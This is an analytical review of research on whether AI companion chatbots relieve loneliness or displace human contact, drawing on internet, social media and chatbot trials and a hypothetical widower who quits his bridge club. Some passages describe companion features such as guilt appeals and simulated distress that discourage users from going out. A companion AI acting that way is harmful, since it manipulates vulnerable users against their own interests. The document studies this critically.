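Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, researchers in Singapore, argue that these losses may fall mostly on people who already have the least company. Their paper, *How AI companions could deepen social inequality*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2026. *The Loneliness Divide* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes the paper as a framework based on existing research, not a new trial.

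The paper describes a "rich-get-richer" pattern. People with strong relationships tend to use companions as a supplement, for instance to rehearse a difficult conversation. People who are isolated or have little access to mental health support are more likely to use them as a substitute. Over time they may lose social skills through lack of practice, which would make human company harder still. The paper also applies a model from safety science, in which harm occurs when weaknesses in several layers of protection line up. It identifies regulation as the most urgent gap, because many countries treat companions as ordinary consumer apps.

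The opposite prediction is also plausible. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* describes a "social compensation" account, in which an extra conversational partner most helps people with few confidants. Someone who already has supportive conversations with family and friends would gain less. The two accounts could both be right if isolated users get the most relief in a given week but lose the most contact over a year.

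Survey evidence gives the Singapore argument some support. *The Rise of AI Companions* found that the link between companion use and well-being varied with how people used chatbots and with their social lives offline. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), which summarises the less favourable results, reports that users with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. People who feel worse may seek more support, so this does not establish that the software caused the lower well-being.

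A wider gap is also not necessarily a harm in the comparative sense. If companions helped well-connected people a lot and isolated people a little, the gap would widen even though everyone was better off. Premise 3 depends more on whether isolated users end up with less than they would have had. They have fewer hours of contact to lose, but losing two hours a week could mean losing their only friend. They also have the most to lose from a badly designed restriction, because they have the fewest alternatives.

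### Responsibility for the design

Premise 4 requires more than a harmful product. Sparrow and Sparrow discuss robots that help staff lift bedridden residents. Residents get better care and no less company if the number of staff stays the same, but they get less company if the care home uses the same robots to employ fewer people. The Sparrows expect care homes to cut staff whatever the designers intend, because staff accounted for 75 to 80 percent of operating costs in Australian high-care homes. The loss of company would then come mainly from the care home's decision, though a manufacturer that advertised the robot as a way to cut staff would share the blame.

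The connection between design and lost contact is more direct when a feature acts on the user. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) proposes tracing each harmful trait to its causes and its effects, which include poorer human relationships. The traits include the lack of a natural endpoint to relationships with companions and a tendency to make users feel protective of them. Possible causes include badly chosen training objectives, which a company can change, and the digital nature of the product, which it can't. The paper describes these causal links as speculative.

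Designers can also cause such effects without intending them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) note that developers typically train AI models to win approval in brief, isolated exchanges, but people use them for long periods. Behaviour that appeals to someone for ten minutes may be bad for them over a year. A company that has seen evidence of this harm and keeps the behaviour is more blameworthy than one that could not have known.

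For premise 5, De Freitas suggests removing guilt appeals and simulated distress while keeping consistent availability, validation and empathic responses. This would address manipulation but might not prevent displacement. If people stay at home because the companion is always available and agreeable, the features he would keep are the ones that cause the harm. Those features are also much of the reason lonely people value the product.

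Zhang and colleagues suggest a larger change, in which companions join users and their partners, family or friends to support conversations and shared activities. That might increase human contact for people who have someone to invite, but it offers much less to those who have nobody.

### The widower and the bridge club

Suppose one of the six who left the bridge club is a 76-year-old widower. He used to play for two hours on Tuesdays and Fridays. In January he began talking to an AI companion for an hour every evening, and by March he had stopped going to the club.

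Whether premise 1 is true depends on why he stopped playing. If he would otherwise have kept playing twice a week, the companion displaced 240 minutes of contact with 420 minutes of use, a displacement rate of about 0.57. If a bad hip would have limited him to one evening a week anyway, the companion displaced only 120 minutes, and the rate is about 0.29. If he had already decided to leave because his regular partner had died, the companion may have displaced none. The order of events is not enough to show which of these cases applies.

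On premise 2, the companion may offer something the club never did, since he can talk to it about his wife at eleven at night, and the players at the club mostly talked about cards. But those players teased him, relied on him to make up a table and would have called if he missed two weeks. The companion might make him feel heard without replacing any of that.

Whether he is worse off, as premise 3 requires, depends partly on what matters in his life. He might be happier in the evenings and still have lost friendships that were good for him. If he says he would like to be back among the others but can't face it, we can think he has lost something without holding an objective view of friendship. It is less clear whether he has been denied what Brownlee's right protects. He still has an opportunity for contact while the club is open and he can get there, even if he doesn't use it, but he may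 not have one once the club closes. The other players lose out in either case, since his absence leaves three people at a table for four.

Whether premise 4 holds depends partly on what happens at half past six on a Tuesday. If he says he is going out and the companion replies that it will be lonely without him, there is a specific feature to blame. De Freitas suggests that older people who have lost family or pets may be especially vulnerable to such appeals, because they have fewer others to care for. If the companion wishes him a good game and he stays in because it is raining, the product has at most made staying in more pleasant.

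Premise 5 holds only if he would have gone to the hall had the companion been designed differently. It could leave out the appeal, ask about his bridge partners or let him block its use on club nights. If one of these changes would have got him there, all five premises hold and he has a reasonable complaint against the designers. If he would have stayed at home regardless, a lift from another member might do more for him than any change to the software.

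## Evidence from the internet and social media

The first well-known test of whether software reduces human contact came in the mid-1990s, when American families were starting to get the internet at home. In *Internet paradox*, Kraut, Patterson and colleagues (1998) followed 169 people in 73 Pittsburgh households during their first one to two years online. The project, called HomeNet, gave each family a computer and an internet connection. Software recorded how long people spent online, how much email they handled and how many websites they visited. Participants answered questions about their social lives and mood before they started and again in 1997.

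The more people used the internet, the more their conversation with family at home declined and their social circles shrank. Heavier users also became lonelier and more depressed. The researchers called this a paradox because the participants mainly used the internet to communicate. *The New York Times* ran the story under the headline "Sad, Lonely World Discovered in Cyberspace".

HomeNet was more informative than a single survey because it followed the same people over time. But every family got the internet, so the study had no control group to show what would have happened without it, as students at Stanford University pointed out in a course project. The researchers could only compare heavier users with lighter ones. A quarrel with friends, for example, could have led a teenager both to go online more and to feel lonelier.

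The families also had stronger social ties than most people at the start, so they had more contact to lose than most later users. Few of their friends and relatives were online yet, so they had fewer people to email.

### The effects fade

Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues (2002), in *Internet Paradox Revisited*, went back to the HomeNet families and found that most of the negative effects had disappeared. Their analysis covered 208 people, more than in the original study, because it included anyone in the wider project who had completed two of the three surveys.

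In a chapter based on this work, *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001), the same team reports that loneliness increased with internet use during the first 12 to 18 months but not afterwards. Depressive symptoms increased with use at first and then decreased with it. Over the whole period, heavier use was no longer associated with shrinking social circles or less family conversation, but it was still associated with increasing stress.

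The participants may have learned to use the internet better, or the internet may have become more useful to them. The number of Americans with access at home more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1998, which meant that many more of the participants' friends could answer an email. The researchers favoured the second explanation, but they could not tell the two apart by following one group of people. Part of the original result may also have been due to chance.

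They then tried to run a proper experiment with people in the Pittsburgh area who had recently bought a computer or a television. They offered free internet service to a random half of the computer buyers and paid the other half $225 instead. Within six months, 84 percent of the households that got the money had arranged their own internet access, compared with 94 percent of those offered it free. Because the groups now differed so little in internet access, the researchers went back to comparing people by how much they used the internet.

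Among the 406 people in this sample, heavier users mostly did better. Their local and distant social circles grew more, and they spent more time face to face with friends and family. They also became more stressed and less keen to stay in the Pittsburgh area. Watching television was the only home activity that declined overall as people got online. This suggests that internet use mainly replaced television, but the study had no working control group, so the finding is not conclusive.

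### The "rich get richer" pattern

The averages hid a difference between extraverts and introverts. Extraverts who used the internet more became less lonely, while introverts who used it more became lonelier. Heavier use was also associated with higher self-esteem and fewer negative feelings among extraverts, and with lower self-esteem and more negative feelings among introverts.

Kraut and Kiesler's team called this the "rich get richer" pattern, the idea being that sociable people have more friends to write to and more of the skills online conversation requires. According to Carnegie Mellon News (2001), Kraut thought extraverts, who like making new friends, were using the new technology to express themselves. The findings on extraverts went against the rival social compensation account.

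The evidence that people with more social support gained more is weaker than the evidence on extraverts. Kiesler and colleagues report that social support made a significant difference to only two outcomes, family communication and computer skill, and not to loneliness. They tested enough combinations that one or two significant results might have appeared by chance. Extraversion is also a poor measure of how much company someone has, since an introvert may have several close friends and an extravert may have just moved to a new city. So the study gives some support to the worry that software helps sociable people most, but it is weak evidence about isolated people.

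*Impact of Internet use on the Other Side of the Digital Divide* suggests another reason why benefits might be uneven. Researchers gave computers and internet access to 117 adults in a low-income community in the American Midwest and recorded their use for 16 months. Participants averaged 43 minutes a day online but sent only about three emails a week. Internet use had no detectable effect on their number of close friends, their time with family or their mood.

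The researchers' explanation is that email is useful only to people whose friends and relatives also have it, and many participants' friends and relatives probably did not. An AI companion works even if no one else is online, so these participants might have found one much more useful than email. It would also have given them less reason to contact other people.

### Tests of social media

Social media revived the argument about a decade later. Jeffrey Hall, a communication researcher at the University of Kansas, has done much of the research on whether social media displace face-to-face contact, and he is sceptical that they do. *Two tests of social displacement through social media use* (Hall, Kearney and Xing, 2018) looked for the effect over years and then over hours.

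The first test used a long-running panel of 2,774 Americans from Generation X, surveyed between 2009 and 2011, when many people of that age were joining Facebook. The surveys asked about direct contact, which included going out, visiting friends, talking on the phone and attending meetings. If social media displaced direct contact, new users should have started doing less of these things. The researchers found no consistent sign that they did.

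The one exception was that people who had adopted social media by 2009 had less direct contact in 2011. Hall, Johnson and Ross argue in *Where Does the Time Go?* that this was probably a chance result, because adoption was unrelated to contact in 2009 and 2010, and trivial associations can look significant in a sample this large. That is a reasonable reading, but a slow effect would also appear only later. If someone stops organising dinners, her friends may keep inviting her out for a year or two before they stop too.

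The second test covered much shorter periods. *Study dispels notion that social media displaces human contact* (University of Kansas, 2018) describes how the researchers texted 116 people, half of them students, five times a day for five days. Each text asked about their social media use and direct contact in the previous ten minutes. People who had been on social media earlier in the day were no more likely to be alone later, and no less likely to be talking to someone close to them. This is good evidence against a simple trade-off within a day, but it can't rule out changes that build up over months. The researchers regard the right time scale as an open question.

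A German study by Dienlin, Masur and Trepte, which Hall, Johnson and Ross cite, found that people who communicated more actively on social networking sites had more face-to-face conversations six months later.

Hall and Liu (2022), in *Social media use, social displacement, and well-being*, reviewed this literature and found very little direct or causal evidence that time on social media replaces time face to face. They think it most likely replaces time with other media. They also distinguish differences between people from changes within one person, which can point in opposite directions. Consider two invented users:

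| | Social media, ordinary week | Time with friends, ordinary week | Social media, heavy week | Time with friends, heavy week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing woman | 7 hours | 14 hours | 9 hours | 13 hours |
| Reserved man | 2 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours | 3 hours |

Suppose a woman spends more time on social media each week than another person does, and also more time with friends. A survey of people like these two would show that heavier social media users have fuller social lives. But suppose also that whenever either of them spends two extra hours online, they spend one hour less with friends. A researcher would have to follow each person over time to see this. Even then, something else might explain both changes, such as a cold that keeps the woman at home with her phone.

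The effect may also be too small for these studies to detect. The participants in *Where Does the Time Go?* used social media for an average of 72 minutes a day. At the displacement rate of 0.05 from the American time diaries, they would lose less than four minutes of socialising a day, or about 25 minutes a week. A study of a hundred or so people could easily miss a difference that small, though it would add up to about 22 hours over a year.

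### What people do when they give it up

Deactivation experiments avoid much of this uncertainty by assigning people at random to stop using the product. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had a randomly chosen group of Facebook users deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. These users spent less time online and more time socialising with family and friends, and their well-being improved. They also watched more television alone, so only part of the extra offline time went to other people. This is the best experimental evidence that social media displaces contact, though it relies on self-reported time use.

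A smaller trial by Hall, Johnson and Ross had a different result. They assigned daily social media users to abstain for one, two, three or four weeks or to carry on as usual, and had them account for 16 hours of each day in a diary. The extra time went mainly to activities such as browsing and work, not to close friends and family. People also socialised less with colleagues and classmates, although the researchers did not find this when they compared the same people on and off social media.

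The trial has weaknesses. The researchers excluded 31 people who failed to stay off social media, and those who succeeded may have differed from them. Some participants said they had started calling, texting or meeting people more, but the diaries did not confirm this. Hall's team also cautions that what people do when they break a habit may not be what they gave up when they formed it. This applies to every study of this kind, since someone whose card game ended years ago, for example, cannot rejoin it by closing her account.

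*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Before the 2020 American presidential election, the researchers paid 27 percent of participants to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest to deactivate for only the first week, so the results show the effect of five extra weeks away.

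A combined score for happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations in the Facebook group and 0.041 in the Instagram group. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of outcomes tested. For comparison, psychological interventions improve such scores by about 0.27 standard deviations on average. The survey did not measure loneliness.

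The most useful result on displacement comes from participants who let the researchers track their phones. Other apps took up most of the time freed from Facebook and all of the time freed from Instagram. The researchers therefore expected no change in offline time for the Instagram group and a moderate change for the Facebook group. Earlier trials relied on participants' own accounts, which did not clearly show this switch to other apps.

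This weakens the case that Instagram alone keeps people from their friends, but it does not rule out that social media as a whole does. A person who deletes one app still has the others, so the trial compares using Instagram with using other apps slightly more. Participants could also keep using Messenger and WhatsApp, which people use to make plans to meet. And the trial ran during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people were avoiding company anyway.

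Reason (2025) quotes a critic who objects that the mood questions were not clinically validated and that the weeks before an election reveal little about ordinary use. Fewer than 1 percent of the people invited completed the experiment, and the researchers warn against generalising beyond the sample. Several of them worked for Meta, which owns both platforms, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

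Other recent studies have looked at loneliness directly, with mixed results. PsyPost's *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness* describes an experiment in which a one-hour daily cap made distressed young people less lonely. UBC Psychology's *How to reduce social media stress by leaning in* reports on a study led by Amori Mikami, in which some young people gave up social media and others learned to use it more thoughtfully. Both approaches had benefits, including for loneliness, so quitting may not be necessary. *Can Social Media Detox Affect Mental Health?* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) covers a study of young adults who spent a week without social media. The researchers measured loneliness, but the main improvements reported were in depression, anxiety and insomnia.

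Even where loneliness fell, people did not necessarily see more of each other. They may have felt better because they stopped comparing themselves with others or slept more. By contrast, the people who gave up AI assistants in the trial by Zhao and colleagues reported more in-person contact.

### The national decline in face-to-face time

Hall plotted official time-use data from 1995 to 2021 for the United States, Britain and Australia. *In-person socialization down, but social media isn't to blame* (University of Kansas, 2022) reports that face-to-face time fell steadily in all three countries, at similar rates. The decline began well before social media and continued through the pandemic.

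Hall blames work and commuting. People who work longer hours spend more of their leisure time alone, and those who no longer had to commute during the pandemic tended to spend the saved time working. This is some evidence against the hypothesis that people will spend saved time with each other, although lockdowns made this an unusually hard test.

The decline began before social media, so social media did not start it. Social media could still have helped continue it, because a trend can keep the same slope while its causes change. Television or longer working hours might have driven the fall in the 1990s, and phones might have driven it later. The final figures also include lockdowns, so they are a poor guide to normal life, and they end before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Time diaries are also poorly suited to recording very brief contact, such as a few words with a cashier.

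National trends also can't show what any individual gave up to use social media. Suppose that over 20 years the people in a town start working longer and see their friends less, and that they also swap an hour of evening television for an hour of Instagram. Social media use would rise as face-to-face time fell, even though the time spent on Instagram came from television. Hall and Liu use this difference between populations and individuals to explain why displacement can seem obvious when studies of individuals find so little of it.

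An experiment that removes software from one person at a time can miss a real effect on in-person contact. If most of a teenager's friends now spend Saturday at home on their phones, deleting her own apps will not give her anyone to meet. The experiment would find no gain in contact, even if the software had caused the whole group to meet less often. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that the effects could differ if many users deactivated at once.

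One way to look for such an effect is to compare whole communities. Allcott's team cites a study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, who used Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges in 2004 and 2005 to show that its arrival worsened students' mental health. But Facebook had no news feed then, and worse mental health does not necessarily mean less contact. A more direct test would be to have whole schools or groups of friends give up an app together and then record how much they saw of each other.

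## Whether AI companions relieve loneliness

AI companions offer company themselves, whereas social media mostly connect people with other people. Experiments with AI companions can therefore test, at least for loneliness, premise 2 of the case against designers, that software does not supply what human contact gives. Researchers have given some people a chatbot and others a human partner, another activity or nothing, and compared how lonely they felt. People usually feel less lonely just after talking to a companion chatbot, but in controlled trials lasting two to four weeks, chatbot users have not ended up less lonely than the comparison groups.

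### Relief straight after a conversation

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence in favour of companions. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the idea came from investors in the companion app Replika, who told De Freitas that it made users less lonely. The team first looked at app-store reviews and found that almost 20 percent of Replika's mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4 percent of ChatGPT's. Reviews that mentioned loneliness also gave higher ratings. The reviews are weak evidence that companions reduce loneliness, because people who got nothing from an app may have deleted it without leaving a review.

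The team then ran an experiment in which online workers spent 15 minutes on one of five activities. Some talked to a GPT-3 chatbot that the researchers had set up to be upbeat and talkative. Others exchanged typed messages with another participant, talked to the chatbot believing it was a person, watched YouTube, or did nothing. Everyone rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

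| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | −6.8 |
| Talking to a person | 46 | 38.4 | −7.1 |
| Talking to a chatbot they thought was a person | 32 | 42.7 | −9.9 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | −3.1 (not statistically significant) |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | +4.9 |

The chatbot and the human partner relieved loneliness by almost the same amount. But the partner was a stranger from the same website, paid to chat by text for 15 minutes, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot is as good as a friend. The groups were also so small that the study could easily have missed a real five-point difference between them. The figures cover only 227 of the 601 people recruited, mainly because many failed a confusing comprehension question. The results were similar when the researchers included those people.

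A larger experiment, with 1,381 people, tested why the chatbot helped. It compared three GPT-4 chatbots with different instructions. One was a caring companion, one was an assistant that answered formally and without emotion, and one would only do arithmetic, unit conversions and grammar. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after people used the companion and 2.1 after they used the assistant, and hardly changed after they used the third chatbot. On average, users rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 for the companion, 25 for the assistant and 12 for the third. In the statistical analysis, feeling heard explained more of the companion's advantage than how competent the chatbot seemed.

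The experiment doesn't establish that explanation, though it is plausible. The researchers changed the chatbot's whole manner at once, and someone who felt better for another reason might have judged it a better listener. The assistant was also colder than most commercial ones, so the result doesn't show that ordinary assistants do little for loneliness.

Talking to a companion also distracts people and gets them to talk about themselves, and either might help without their feeling heard. The journal version of the paper, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), reports that neither distraction nor self-disclosure is enough to explain the effect. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a business school's summary of a seminar by De Freitas, adds that the chatbot relieved loneliness more than journaling, where people disclose things but get no reply.

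The team also ran a week-long study in which 314 people talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day and 362 others only answered questions about their loneliness. The companion's users averaged 37 points on the loneliness scale before a session, and their scores dropped after every daily session, by 5.9 points on average. But from one day to the next their scores fell by only about a point, so most of the relief from one session must have worn off by the next. Scores fell at a similar rate among the people who never used the chatbot.

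The working paper's abstract said that the companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". The journal version's abstract refers to "momentary reductions in loneliness after use", which describes the result better.

### Loneliness weeks later

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia tested whether repeated conversations have a longer-lasting effect. They published the trial in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, and UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes it. The researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another first-year student, chat with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or write one sentence about their day. The students did this daily for two weeks and completed the UCLA loneliness scale before the trial and on day 15.

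Only the students who texted a peer became significantly less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that their loneliness fell by about 9 percent, compared with about 2 percent for both the students who talked to the chatbot Sam and those who kept a journal. Students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling, but two weeks of chatting reduced their loneliness no more than writing 14 sentences in a journal did.

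The researchers analysed the conversations and found that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. The students expressed less empathy towards Sam than other students did towards a fellow student, and Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. This fits the Sparrows' view that a friend's demands help make friendship rewarding, though the trial did not test the idea separately.

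Another, simpler explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend. Li told Hepburn, in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, that about a third of the students in human pairs exchanged contact details. The researchers left the chat rooms open for an extra week, and 33 percent of the pairs kept talking, compared with 14 percent of Sam's users. Some of the fall in loneliness may have come from the prospect of a new friendship. The comparison is still fair, because a chatbot can't spend time with a student outside the chat, for example in a study group.

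The trial has limits. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) notes that the human pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, and that most of the students were not very lonely to begin with. Sam also ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that is well out of date.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 American adults to either chat with Replika, a commercial chatbot, or play word games such as Wordle, for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. Of these, 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or on an 18-item scale of social health, which covers areas such as satisfaction with friendships and a sense of belonging.

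But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial would often have missed an effect smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations. De Freitas and colleagues measured relief of only 0.20 standard deviations after each session in their week-long study. Guingrich and Graziano's result therefore makes a large lasting benefit or harm unlikely, but it provides little evidence about a small one.

In the same study, Replika's users reported a stronger desire for company after one and two weeks than the people playing word games, though the difference had disappeared by day 21. This goes against the idea that a chatbot dulls the wish for company, but participants were asked about wanting "someone to talk to" or "company", which users might have thought a chatbot could provide. People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had helped their relationships, yet their social health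 scores were no different. Users' own accounts of how a companion has affected their social lives may therefore be unreliable.

A much larger French trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), found harm. It had 12,365 participants, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The researchers asked half of them to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. Those asked to talk to AI found the conversations pleasant, but they became lonelier, more depressed, less satisfied with life and more likely to eat dinner alone.

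This trial is hard to dismiss because it was large, but the harm may have been slight. *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the researchers' registered plan, aimed for a sample that could detect a difference of just 0.06 standard deviations. The control group also had no daily task, so the trial can't separate the effect of AI from that of dwelling on personal matters every day. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations may prolong rumination or reinforce grievances, but a month of writing about one's problems in a notebook might do the same.

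### Why the results differ

| Trial | Chatbot compared with | When people rated their loneliness | Result for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, 15 minutes | A stranger, YouTube or nothing | Straight after | Less lonely, about as much as with the stranger |
| De Freitas and colleagues, one week | Answering questions only | Straight after each session | Less lonely each time |
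| Li and colleagues, two weeks | Texting a peer or journaling | On day 15 | No better than journaling |
| Guingrich and Graziano, three weeks | Word games | In weekly surveys | No significant difference |
| Fréget and colleagues, four weeks | Carrying on as usual | After four weeks | Lonelier |

Most of the disagreement among studies comes from when they measure loneliness. Suppose a woman who has just moved to a new city is lonely all day and talks to an AI companion every evening. If a researcher asks how lonely she feels right after a conversation, she will probably say she feels better. If the researcher asks two weeks later how often she feels left out, her answer may be the same as before she downloaded the app. Both answers would be accurate, but only the second shows whether her life has become less lonely.

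In the longer trials, users could count the chatbot as companionship when they filled in the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which made the test fairly generous to chatbots. Even so, users' scores did not improve on average relative to the comparison groups.

How much a companion appears to help also depends on what it is compared with. Sitting alone for 15 minutes with no phone made people lonelier, so almost any pleasant activity would seem helpful by comparison. Word games and journaling are stricter comparisons because they also give people something to do each day. Without a comparison group, a fall in loneliness is difficult to interpret. Fang and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, and loneliness fell slightly, but everyone in the trial used it. In the week-long study by De Freitas and colleagues, people who only answered questions also became less lonely.

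Novelty probably explains only part of the relief. The drop in loneliness in the week-long study was largest on the first day, then stayed about the same size for the other six. Evidence over longer periods is mixed. Guingrich and Graziano describe an experiment by Croes and Antheunis in which 118 people talked to an older chatbot, Mitsuku, seven times over three weeks and liked it less as time went on. In a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, people who used newer chatbots became more attached to them.

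Almost everyone in these trials used a chatbot because a researcher asked them to. Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial ended, 22 percent of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it, compared with 62 percent of the word-game players. People who seek out a companion may get more from it than people paid to try one. But studies of people who chose a companion themselves, including those that follow users for a year, are prone to selection bias, because these people may already differ from those who don't use one.

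### Trials with older adults

Older people who live alone are closer to the users that supporters of companions have in mind, but there is less evidence about them. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier reviews which found that robot pets did not significantly reduce loneliness, though some studies with older adults were more promising.

*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a more encouraging study of 60 older adults living alone, half of whom had an AI care robot for two months. Their loneliness, isolation and depression improved relative to the control group. In interviews, participants talked about companionship, but also about having a routine again and feeling more capable, so the robot's company may not have been the only thing that helped. In another study in the review, loneliness fell among some users of a robot called Hyodol, but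 not by a statistically significant amount.

Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, recruited 73 people aged 65 or over in and around Tokyo who lived alone and felt lonely. For four weeks, participants had a small humanoid robot that reminded them of daily tasks and let them talk with family members and human operators. According to *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*, they could use it to talk at any time of day or night. Because people were behind many of the conversations, the trial was closer to a test of a communication device, and it can't show whether a machine's own company relieves loneliness.

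Osmonbekov reports a decline in loneliness in a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot. Showing that the chatbot caused the decline would require a comparison group.

### The case for people with few alternatives

The strongest case for companions is that even temporary relief is worth having. Li calls a chatbot a "digital painkiller", meaning that it treats the symptom and leaves the loneliness in place, but people in chronic pain take painkillers every day for good reason. A housebound man who feels less lonely for an hour each evening has a better evening, even if he is just as lonely the next morning. If nobody would have called during that hour, he may have given up very little human contact.

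People like him might also benefit more than the average participant in these trials. According to Sasin's report of De Freitas's seminar, the loneliest users gained the most. Some of this may be a statistical artefact, because people with unusually high loneliness scores tend to score closer to the average the next time, whatever they do. Discussing her own results, Elizabeth Dunn, senior author of the study with Sam, told UBC that students have many chances to meet people and that companions could be more valuable to isolated people such as elderly adults.

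De Freitas cites a study in which 3 percent of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. Nobody can tell from such reports what would have happened without the app. But if even some of those users are right, a rule that removed companions altogether could do serious harm.

Still, an AI companion is rarely the only alternative to being alone. De Freitas and colleagues cite a trial in which people became less lonely over four weeks when trained callers phoned them for about ten minutes, two to five times a week. Li's peer texting was also cheap, and it produced new acquaintances. De Freitas and colleagues reply that such programmes need people to run them, which limits how many users they can reach, especially in remote areas. That is a fair point where a council has no callers to offer, but a weaker one where it could afford callers and buys chatbots because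 they cost less.

No trial described here compared an AI companion with regular calls from a person among people who have almost no other company. To measure lasting relief in such a trial, researchers would need to ask participants about loneliness at times unconnected with the conversations. They would also need a group that received neither, because many isolated people now have neither.

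## Whether AI companions reduce time with people

People who use AI companions heavily tend to spend less time with other people, but nobody has yet shown how much of that difference the companions cause. The loneliness trials can't answer this question, because either loneliness or contact can change without the other. Premise 1 of the case against designers, that users have less human contact than they otherwise would, needs evidence about contact itself.

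Users' own accounts suggest that AI companions replace some conversations with people. In the survey of American teenagers that De Freitas cites, about a third had chosen an AI companion over a real person for an important or serious conversation. But a girl who tells a chatbot about her parents' divorce instead of telling a friend may still spend just as much time with that friend. To find out whether companions reduce time with people, researchers have to compare users with similar people who don't use them, or follow users long enough to see whether that time changes.

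### Why companion users are hard to compare with other people

A companion app can look isolating in surveys even if it has no effect on how many people its users see. Suppose a man moves to a city where he knows nobody and downloads a companion app in February. He joins a running club in June and deletes the app in July. A researcher would record him as a heavy user with almost no company in March and as a non-user with plenty of company in August.

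Selection of this kind can affect who starts using a companion, how much they use it each month and when they stop, and it is probably common. *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, a news item from the Finnish research institute HIIT, describes interviews in which users often said they had turned to companions during loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown.

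Following the same users over time helps, but the results could still mislead without non-users for comparison. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes research by the psychologist Valeria Pfeifer, who used audio recordings of more than 2,000 people to estimate how much they talked. Between 2005 and 2019, the average number of words spoken per day fell by 338 each year. If that trend has continued, companion users would probably talk less after a year even if they had never used the app.

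### Which comes first

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. They asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes, such as regular conversation, companionship or advice on life decisions. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four. In each survey, 26 to 30 percent of respondents reported some social use.

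Repeated surveys let researchers examine the order of events. If loneliness leads people to chatbots, people who are lonelier in January should use chatbots more in May. If chatbots make people lonelier, heavier use in January should be followed by greater loneliness in May. Both effects could occur at once.

The results depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. One measure was a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt from others. People who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months after that. The second measure covered social connection more broadly. People who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but heavier use did not predict a significant fall in connection.

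Dunn's explanation in the Association for Psychological Science article is that feelings of isolation shift more easily than people's general sense of connection, which is part of a fairly stable self-image that a few months of chatbot use would hardly change. That is plausible, but it is also plausible that the result on one of the two measures was due to chance. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

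The order of events also doesn't prove cause. Suppose a woman's closest friend starts to drift away in the spring, and she begins talking to a chatbot in May but realises only in September how alone she feels. Her chatbot use came before she noticed her loneliness, but losing the friend explains both. The researchers did ask about sudden changes, including moving house, breaking up, starting a relationship and becoming a parent, and Hedrih reports that these did not lead to more chatbot use. But those questions would not have covered a friendship that faded slowly.

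Neither measure counted contact, so the study is better evidence about loneliness than about displacement.

### A year on Character.AI

Zhang and colleagues did ask about in-person contact in their panel study of Character.AI users. The first survey included 1,182 American adults, and 439 of them completed a second one about a year later. In the second survey, participants reported how much time a day they had spent with other people in person over the past week, choosing from six answers that ranged from less than 10 minutes to more than 3 hours.

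At the second survey, people who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensively than average reported spending 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. Each standard deviation less time with people was associated with reported well-being 0.14 standard deviations lower. The researchers multiplied these two figures to estimate how much of the connection between chatbot use and well-being might be explained by time with people. This indirect effect is about −0.02 standard deviations.

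| Chatbot use at the second survey | Link with time in person | Link between time in person and well-being | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | −0.17 | 0.14 | −0.024 |
| Use for companionship | −0.14 | 0.15 | −0.021 |
| Telling the chatbot personal things | −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.023 |

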